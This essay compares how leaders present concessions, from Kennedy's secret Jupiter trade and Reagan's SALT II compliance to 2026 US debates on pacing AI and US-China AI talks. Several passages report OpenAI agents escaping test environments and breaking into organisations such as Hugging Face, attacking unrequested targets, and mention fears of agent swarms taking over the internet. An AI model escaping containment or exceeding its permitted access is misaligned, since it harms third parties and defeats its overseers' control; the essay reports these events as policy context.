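| 1988 | Bundy's *Danger and Survival* | The small group had approved a private assurance and denied any deal |
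| 1989 | Sorensen, at a conference in Moscow | The Jupiters were part of the deal |
| 1994 | Dobrynin's cable of 27 October, in English | What Dobrynin reported at the time |

Robert Kennedy wrote about the deal in his diary, which Sorensen edited for publication as *Thirteen Days* after Kennedy's death in 1968. In January 1989 Dobrynin complained that the book did not properly reflect the deal, and Sorensen made what he called a confession. The diary had been "very explicit", he said, but the trade was still secret when he prepared the book, so "I took it upon myself to edit that out".

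The secret held for about 26 years, until Bundy's book, although people who followed the subject had suspected it for much of that time. The historian Barton Bernstein (1980) was already asking whether Kennedy had really rejected the Soviet proposal. Bundy himself admitted only to an assurance, which the United States would honour as long as nobody in Moscow called it a bargain. But a promise made that night on condition that the other side withdrew its missiles and kept quiet is a bargain in any ordinary sense. The last transcripts of the tapes came out in 2004, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

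### What secrecy bought and what it cost

Kennedy did well politically after the crisis. His Gallup approval rose from just over 60 percent in October to about 74 percent in November. In the midterm elections on 6 November, the Democrats gained Senate seats and lost only a few in the House, fewer than a president's party usually loses in midterms. But most of this could have come from voters' relief that the Soviet missiles were leaving without a nuclear war. Crediting the secrecy would require knowing how voters would have reacted to the same outcome if the trade had been public.

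Americans might have minded the missile trade less than Kennedy feared. Removing missiles from both Cuba and Turkey looks like an equal bargain, and Americans in Gottfried and Trager's experiment liked equal settlements best. Khrushchev called the American concession "symbolic" because the Jupiter missiles in Turkey were already obsolete. But he had lied about putting missiles in Cuba, and critics would have said that Kennedy was rewarding him for it at Turkey's expense. With an election nine days away, Kennedy had good reason to keep the trade secret.

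Secrecy probably did more for relations with the allies. If the concession had been public, European governments would have wondered whether Washington would trade away their defences too, and the Turks would have had a legitimate grievance. Secrecy let Kennedy avoid that argument during the crisis, when it would have done the most damage.

The secrecy damaged Stevenson's reputation, and Khrushchev had to accept what looked like a humiliation. According to a column in the Daily Mirror, *Iran and the Cuban nuclear missile crisis*, Dobrynin later told Leslie Gelb, a former Pentagon official, that if Khrushchev had arranged a leak, the outcome need not have looked like "such a glorious retreat". Kennedy also came to depend on Soviet silence. Once the missiles had gone, the warning that any mention would void the promise lost its force, and Moscow could have embarrassed him at any time, including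 during the 1963 Senate debate on the test ban, when he was denying a different secret deal.

### Gelb's argument

Gelb thinks the secrecy did much more harm to later presidents. In *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* (Gelb 2012), he argues that Americans came to believe that Khrushchev had given everything and Kennedy nothing. This set a standard of toughness that no later leader could meet, "because it never happened in the first place". Presidents who considered compromising with an enemy looked weak beside this false image of Kennedy.

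Hidden concessions can mislead people who study the record honestly. Suppose leaders face ten crises. They stand firm in five and quietly trade something in the other five, but claim to have stood firm in all ten. Two of the crises where they stood firm end peacefully, as do four of those where they traded. In the public record, firmness appears to have worked in six of ten crises, or 60 percent. Its true success rate is 40 percent, while the rate for trading is 80 percent.

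Officials thought the crisis had lessons to teach. Bundy was still keeping the trade secret the following spring when, according to an essay in Commentary, he told an audience in Boston that the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance".

Gelb's best evidence comes from his own work at the Pentagon. He told WNYC Studios that Johnson wanted to start negotiations with North Vietnam at the end of 1968, but Rusk ruled out any compromise on a non-communist South Vietnam. Gelb says that the missile crisis was very much part of the conversation and that Johnson believed the myth. Rusk did not believe it, because he had proposed the assurance about the Jupiters himself. The myth therefore cannot explain his own refusal to compromise, though he may have been following a president it had misled. The historian Eliot Cohen, cited in a United States Institute of Peace report, argues that overconfidence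 after the crisis helped lead to Vietnam. His argument has the same problem, because several of the overconfident advisers knew about the trade.

American leaders also had other reasons to avoid compromise. Gelb acknowledges that they disliked dealing with communists long before 1962. After that year, every president from Kennedy to Reagan signed some arms agreement with Moscow. In *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman 2012), Gelb claims more modestly that the myth "just made it more difficult" for presidents to do what common sense required. That is plausible, but nobody can say how large the effect was.

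Stephen Sestanovich (2012), in *Of Myths and Missiles*, objects that Kennedy did compromise in public, by promising not to invade Cuba. People who believed that he had given nothing were overlooking a concession that both leaders had advertised. Sestanovich also argues that the threat of American force made Khrushchev retreat, rather than any concession. Khrushchev had already told his colleagues that he would back down when he heard about the offer on Turkey, as Gelb accepts. But the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein think that the offer and Robert Kennedy's conciliatory tone succeeded where threats alone might have failed.

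Kennedy's defenders can also argue that an open trade might have prevented any settlement. NATO had approved the missiles, so Kennedy would have had to consult the allies while the Soviet bases in Cuba were becoming operational, or announce the trade without consulting them. Bundy believed that some of the president's own advisers would have called even a private assurance a betrayal. An open quarrel in Washington or NATO could have used up the day or two that Kennedy thought he had. But Khrushchev had publicly asked for the trade and was very unlikely to refuse it, so the risk came entirely from the American side. If Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw, the settlement did not depend on a trade, but Kennedy could not have known that.

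This defence justifies secrecy during the weekend of the crisis much better than in the years that followed. Once the Jupiters had gone, revealing the deal could no longer have wrecked the settlement. It could still have upset allies and hurt Kennedy's chances of re-election, but those reasons had largely disappeared by 1969, when Sorensen cut the deal out of the diary. The defence therefore does not answer Gelb's complaint, which is mostly about those later years.

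### Reagan and the treaty he would not undercut

Reagan openly complied with Carter's unratified SALT II treaty, but he described his policy in a way that spared him from saying he was obeying the treaty or that it was any good. While campaigning in 1980, he had called it "fatally flawed". In a Memorial Day speech in May 1982, he said the United States would "refrain from actions which undercut" existing arms agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint (Reagan Library, 1982). In practice, this meant staying within the treaty's limits.

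The formula was hardest to maintain in 1985, when a new Trident submarine was about to put the United States over a SALT II limit. The treaty allowed each country 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with several warheads, so the navy would have to retire an older Poseidon submarine to comply. Reagan's advisers also believed that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, notably by deploying a forbidden new missile.

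The advisers debated the problem in June, and much of the debate was about language, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Weinberger wanted to stop observing a "fatally flawed" treaty. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, said the issue was how to get into "the best propaganda position". Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, pointed out that the only real decision concerned one submarine. They could retire it under either a policy of restraint or a tougher one, so the issue was "how you fashion the words". Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answer yet.

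On 10 June 1985, Reagan announced that the navy would dismantle a submarine. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1985), he accused the Soviet Union of cheating, reserved the right to respond, and said he was going "the extra mile" to give Moscow a chance to join in "truly mutual restraint".

Some of Reagan's own officials were unimpressed. One complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that "the new policy says we're going to get tough--next time" (*REAGAN: President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*). Senator James McClure called dismantling the submarine "nutty", and Senator Pete Wilson would have preferred to put it in dry dock. But the newspaper found that conservatives had muted their criticism. The tough language gave McClure something to support. He praised the policy statement in general because he thought it made clear to the Soviets that they could not get away with violations.

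Specialists recognized the concession despite the disguise. In a December paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, Kim Holmes (1985) complained that the United States was obeying an unratified treaty "as if it were law" and destroying perfectly good submarines. He warned that full compliance would require the United States to give up at least 1,320 warheads by 1991, while the Soviet Union would have to scrap about 558 missiles. That comparison is misleading, since one missile can carry several warheads. Senator Steve Symms (1985) reminded Reagan in a letter that nine senators had twice asked him to confront Gorbachev about Soviet violations.

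The formula was probably not the only reason the criticism stayed mild. Reagan had a reputation as a hawk, and he was giving up very little. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the June meeting that keeping or retiring the old submarines would make little difference to the outcome of a war. The treaty also constrained the Soviet Union, which had missile production lines ready to expand.

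The disguise also became harder to maintain, because each new Trident or bomber reopened the question of the SALT II limits. At a White House meeting in spring 1986, Reagan asked whether they could "finesse SALT II" by announcing some other limit as the goal, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Nitze proposed retiring two more submarines on the grounds that overhauling them was "not economic". Weinberger objected that restraint "isn't your policy".

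Reagan used Nitze's explanation when he abandoned the policy on 27 May. His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), presented compliance as defiance. He said he would dismantle the two submarines because of "military and economic realities", and that he had dismantled the earlier one "not to comply with or abide by" the treaty. The United States would remain "technically in observance" until it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles later that year, which would break a separate limit of 1,320 on such bombers and multiple-warhead missile launchers combined. The Los Angeles Times (1986) noted that officials emphasised the coming violation over the continuing compliance.

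The bomber entered service on 28 November. Reagan's staff tried to make the breach look routine, advising him in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter) to President Reagan* not to portray it as "a major new decision" and to let the Pentagon announce it. This worked less well than the 1985 formula. Senator Sam Nunn said the step would help the Soviet Union more than the United States (*Los Angeles Times*, *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*). French President François Mitterrand said it would have been wise to keep complying (Stars and Stripes, 1986). The House of Representatives had already voted to cut off money for weapons that broke the treaty's limits (Norris, Cochran and colleagues, 1987). Reagan seems to have drawn stronger public criticism for ending the restraint than for continuing it, though the arms-for-Iran scandal had broken that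 month and his opponents were already attacking him.

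## The claim that limits on AI help a country win

Reagan kept within the limits of SALT II but avoided admitting that he was obeying the treaty. Some defenders of limits on AI argue more boldly that a country gives up nothing by accepting them, because the country with the safer AI will win. If they are right, a leader who accepts such limits has no need to hide the decision or offer critics something in return.

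The claim takes several forms, and they ask for very different things.

| Argument | What the country gives up | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt trusted systems faster | Some time before each release | Little |
| Secure laboratories keep the lead | Money and some speed | Nothing, and it loses a source of copied work |
| Reliable military AI fights better | Weapons that its own forces could not control | Little |
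| A lead gives time to be careful | Part of the lead | Ground in the race |

Only the argument about a lead requires a country to let its rival catch up. A government determined to race as fast as possible would still want its software to sell, its secrets to be protected and its weapons to stay under its control.

### Trust, security and reliability

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the argument about adoption at the White House in September 2026: "Safety is how trust is earned." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called this the credo of the day. The best evidence for the argument is the trouble that unsafe systems have caused their makers. That summer, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face,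 which hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast.

This suggests that accidents are expensive, but it doesn't show that customers reward safety. Basu writes that the week OpenAI cancelled the release, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

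Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers evidence from hiring. Many recruits told him they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Safety practices can evidently attract scarce staff, but a company soon loses that advantage if its rivals copy them. Amodei wants rivals to copy them because that makes the whole industry safer. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

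The argument about security is harder to dispute. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight. China could do so by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), copying research secrets, or training its own model on the outputs of an American one, which is called distillation. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report for the view that the leading laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state. Better security would deny China these gains, so it is the opposite of a concession. But a company can guard its models and still develop them at full speed, so this argument supports restraint only to the extent that the security work needs time.

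The attack on Hugging Face is also the best argument for reliable military AI. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. A commander who set similar agents loose on an enemy's network could not be sure they would stay there. A country would lose little by giving up such a weapon, as with Nixon's renunciation of germ warfare. The argument weakens as such faults become rarer. An army losing a war might well accept a system that occasionally hits the wrong target if it is much faster than anything the enemy has.

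### From Biden's memorandum to the June 2026 order

President Joe Biden combined most of these arguments in a memorandum of 24 October 2024. Its title lists the aims of advancing American leadership in AI, using AI for national security and fostering "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" (Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in a speech the same day that people are slower to adopt systems they are unsure about. The United States gave up very little under the memorandum, which applied mainly to the government and not to private companies, according to the AGORA policy database entry *National Security Memorandum on AI*. It therefore did not call for any American laboratory to slow down.

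President Donald Trump had the same goal but drew the opposite conclusion. On 23 January 2025 he ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models. In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that worrying about safety would not. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance" and relied on a hands-off policy to win it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

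Two administrations thus used the language of winning to defend nearly opposite policies, one to impose limits and the other to remove them. Voters can't tell from that language which policy is wise.

Safety groups tried to adapt to the new administration. In its recommendations for the Action Plan, the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory off-switches and a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion. It described these limits as "safeguarding US interests" and protecting the presidency from loss of control. But *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the plan released in July as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

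The administration acted when a new model alarmed it. In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. *White House working group on AI*, a Future of Life Institute statement (Hardin, 2026), called this a possible "significant pivot" and described Mythos, a new Anthropic model, as a wake-up call. The order Trump signed in June was milder and let companies decide whether the government would review their models. But that month the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their safeguards. Garekar notes that the government had to rely on export control law, since no AI safety law existed.

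That withdrawal was probably the strictest limit any American government had put on the country's own AI. The administration did not need to argue that restraint was strength, because it could limit an American company with a legal tool designed to keep technology from foreigners.

### Amodei's case for spending the lead

By September, the argument that a lead in AI gives time to be careful had become a national controversy. In July, 1,134 AI lab employees had signed a letter asking the government to build the ability to slow AI development. Then Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

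On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

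He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on.
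3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Amodei wrote that under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that "progress will still seem fast".

His rivals agreed within hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

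These endorsements were somewhat informative, because competitors have an obvious reason to resist a rival's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, which raises the suspicion that it wanted to preserve its lead. That suspicion doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was behind, would agree. But a supportive post doesn't commit anyone to anything. Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, though Berkowitz treats his support as the great surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls.

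### How the essay handles China

Amodei limited his own proposal. He wrote that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as they led their rivals in authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake them. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, and if they didn't, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

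To preserve the lead, Amodei recommended selling China no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, cracking down on unauthorised distillation and tightening security at the laboratories. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that he also told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Amodei offered hawks more pressure on China along with a slower pace at home, much as Kennedy, in the treaty debates, offered the generals underground tests in return for a ban on atmospheric ones.

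A little arithmetic shows how much time a lead can buy. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, measured in months of Chinese progress, and slows to a fraction r of China's speed. The lead then lasts for

T = L / (1 − r)

If American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half of China's speed, China catches up in 12 months. The American companies make six months' worth of progress in that time, which gives them six extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown could last longer before China caught up, but the extra time would still equal the six-month lead.

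Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two". Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months. If both are right, American companies that slowed down alone would lose their lead before they gained the time Amodei wants. To get that time, they need China to slow down too, or a lead that renews itself.

Parrack argues for the second possibility. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though with diminishing returns. Parrack therefore estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the United States slowed down until its six-month lead was gone, it could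 then return to full speed and gain 0.9 months on China every month, which would restore the lead in about seven months.

Computing power is also needed to run finished models. Parrack calculates that if China devoted half of its supply to research, the United States could match that effort and still have roughly 17 times as much as China left over to run AI. This assumes that the United States has nine times China's supply and a single research programme ((9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17). If four competing American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would still be 14.

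This makes pacing look feasible, but only while the advantage in chips lasts. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not pool theirs. The case for a slowdown also depends heavily on the estimate of 1.9, which is rough. If the true figure were 1.2, recovering a six-month lead would take two and a half years.

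It is also unclear what the lead consists of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks whether it means benchmark scores, cyber weapons, robots or the number of factories using AI, and notes that different countries could lead in each. Winning a war with drones takes minerals, factories and trained units as well as a good model. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI which might escape American control would obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, since Amodei listed loss of control as the first danger of the Chinese projects and said military domination might follow if they avoided it. But Bauschard's question about the lead is a good one, because nobody can decide how much of a lead to use up if they cannot measure it.

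### Trump's reply and Sacks's terms

Trump answered on 13 September, while travelling in Ireland and on the flight home. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was leading by a lot (ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He also telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the danger was "a hoax".

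Amodei and Trump agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China, but Amodei wanted to give up some of the lead to improve safety, and Trump saw no danger that justified doing so. Once an advocate of limits has said that losing the lead would be a grave danger, an opponent can reasonably ask why the country should give up any of it. Appeals to competition with China therefore could not settle the argument, which was about whether the risk from AI was real.

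Vance was less dismissive. He said the administration was concerned about the risks, but companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like a Trojan horse. Trump made a similar point by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. By the logic of costly signalling, such a request should have looked sincere, but Trump and Vance suspected a trick.

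David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, wrote in several posts that weekend that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down. He said he would support them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said their motive was partly fear of lawsuits, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face huge liability. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the leading companies.

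Sacks had a point about the first of Amodei's steps, which any company could take alone, but the second would achieve little unless competitors took it too. A company that waits six weeks on its own gives its competitors six weeks to catch up, and the most advanced AI in the world arrives on nearly the same date as it would have otherwise. That is why Amodei wanted an agreement and thought the companies needed the government's help to make one. Altman took a position between the two. He welcomed federal rules but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law to begin.

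On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the companies at the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. He now wanted the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summed up its terms this way: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

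The accord included something close to Amodei's evaluators but no limit on speed. Judged by what the country gave up, it was not a concession. Huang, who had dismissed the risks as overblown two weeks earlier, could comfortably praise it.

Anthropic then took up part of Sacks's dare. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have believed that caution is good for business, which would support the claim that safety helps a company win. Or they may have been relieved that the delay was so short, which would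 suggest that Anthropic had not given up much.

### A ban instead of a slower race

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, argued for restraint without promising that it would help the country win. On 23 September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told the Associated Press (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). He said he did not think people really wanted to build something smarter than human beings that could act outside human control.

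The bill would do far more than pace AI development. According to the summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), it would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

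A country that passed this law while its rivals continued would be making a very large and visible sacrifice. To address this, the sponsors would make it American policy to seek a ban everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. So even the bill most plainly opposed to the race relies partly on export controls, which hold rivals back. But Sanders and Casar want to stop everyone, whereas Amodei wants to keep the United States ahead.

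Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These employees know the technology well, but nobody would expect a safety researcher to be hard to persuade. The theory of the hawk's advantage recommends endorsers who would be, such as a general or a hawkish senator, because their support tells the public more. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

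### Whether talk of winning speeds up the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous in itself. A country that hears its rival is racing has a reason to hurry, and developers in a hurry neglect safety. Such talk can also make conflict more likely. They suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

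The objection applies to pacing because a leader who defends a limit by promising victory may provoke the rival into speeding up, which would shorten the time the limit was meant to provide. In the example of the six-month lead, the United States could run at half of China's speed for 12 months before China caught up. If the promise of victory frightened China into working 25 percent faster and the United States kept its pace, the lead would last only eight months, and American companies would gain four extra months for safety instead of six.

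A worse possibility, according to Bauschard, is that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. On this view, stronger boasts about the lead would make China more tempted to act before the lead becomes permanent.

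The reaction in China to Amodei's essay partly fits the objection. A foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering" on 14 September, the day Trump said only China was happy about it. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chinese readers also saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that it was "self-serving editorializing" by a company whose lead was vanishing.

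But it is hard to blame the language alone. Amodei proposed to deny China advanced chips, which Beijing would not have welcomed however he worded it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept any pacing agreement whose terms leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese development to get a mutual deal. A speech about shared danger might get a politer answer from Beijing, but Beijing would probably still reject the same terms.

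Defenders of competitive language reply that decision-makers listen to nothing else, and that a president who has promised to win a race will not read a proposal that begins by asking to end it. Altman tried another approach, telling *Fortune* that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety. Forlini describes this as an appeal to their egos, and neither man took up the idea in the days that followed.

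Events in 2025 and 2026 only weakly support this reply. The Future of Life Institute spoke of protecting the presidency but did not get the mandatory off-switches it wanted. Amodei called himself a hawk, but critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, still accused him of helping the rival. He might have done even worse with softer language. He was also a poor test of the method because he was, as Basu describes him, a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. Listeners who already distrust a speaker are likely to dismiss hawkish language as mere presentation.

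Competitive language can also change what advocates ask for. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, proposed licensing exports of AI chips and verifying where the chips are. It also recommended developing offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from high-risk AI projects. These policies may be sensible, but they limit other countries. Advocates who adopt the language of security to persuade people to consider restraint at home can end up arguing mainly for restraint abroad, which loses a leader no support among voters and does little to slow the leading laboratories.

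### What Americans say about slowing down

Restraint in AI seems unlikely to lose leaders votes in the United States. The polling organisation AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (8 October 2026) that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

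A leader who refused to limit AI may, unusually, have had more to fear from voters than one who accepted limits. Berkowitz wrote, 51 days before the midterm elections, that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for decisive action to slow AI development. The White House accord came two weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax, which suggests that he felt some pressure to show that someone was in control.

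These results measure worry about AI, however, and neither figure reflects the downside of a slowdown that lets China catch up. About a third of the Americans who supported a test ban in 1963 attached conditions. If the same share of the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast dropped their support for a slowdown on hearing that China was not taking part, a president would keep the support of about 43 percent, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. A poll that asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead of China, or asked about a treaty that bound both countries, would come closer to measuring how much support a president would lose at home.

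Even that would not show whether the language of winning helps. To test this, researchers would need an experiment in which the president gives different groups different reasons for the same limit. One group might hear no reason, another that AI could escape control, another that careful countries win, and another that the United States is far enough ahead to accept the delay. Half of each group should also hear a critic call the limit a gift to China. The experiment should include a version in which China accepts the same limit, because many people may care more about that than about anything the president says.

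Competitive language is aimed largely at officials, senators and generals, and a survey of voters would still not measure its effect on them.

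## How Washington and Beijing presented their AI talks and chip sales

American officials kept talking about beating China in the AI race while they made agreements with it. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. The agreements were modest, and each government described them in terms the other would not have chosen. Meanwhile, Washington was licensing Nvidia chips for sale to Chinese companies. Officials defended those sales as a way to spread American technology, and kept chips out of the AI talks.

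### Beijing in May

On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder reported that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in software and that banks were hurrying to repair their systems.

Bessent claimed that China was talking only because the United States was ahead. He also said that the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", which presented the protocol more as a set of American rules for other countries to adopt than as a bargain with China.

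The United States gave up almost nothing. Both governments want to keep hackers out of their banks, and a protocol aimed at third parties limits neither of them. The protocol might have required sharing some information about safeguards, but Bessent promised nothing that would slow an American AI lab, and said he did not want to "stifle innovation".

Bessent repeated to the Economic Club of New York in June that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked the danger of China overtaking the United States above safety and job losses.

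The Chinese foreign ministry described the same talks as a meeting of equals. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in May that China and the United States should work together "as two leading AI powers" to develop the technology and govern it better. A Chinese government could hardly adopt Bessent's version, in which agreeing to talk meant admitting that China was behind.

Specialists were cautious about the summit. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and concluded that strategic competition was unchanged. In 1985 a Heritage paper had attacked Reagan for obeying SALT II, but this summit set no arms limits. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. A more positive commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai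 (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

### Washington in September

The September summit came less than two weeks after Amodei's call for pacing, which the administration had rejected. On 16 September Bessent nevertheless told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. He began by asserting American strength, saying "The United States remains the leader in AI" (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

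Four days later Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent said more openness was important between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". He presented the idea as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

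Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The exclusion protected the administration from the charge that it was trading its technological lead for a promise of safety. It also kept American negotiators from offering the concession most likely to win a serious Chinese commitment.

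Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That day Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could therefore announce talks about risk without conceding that the risk justified any limit.

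The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by November, and open a channel for reporting incidents. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each country would have to report.

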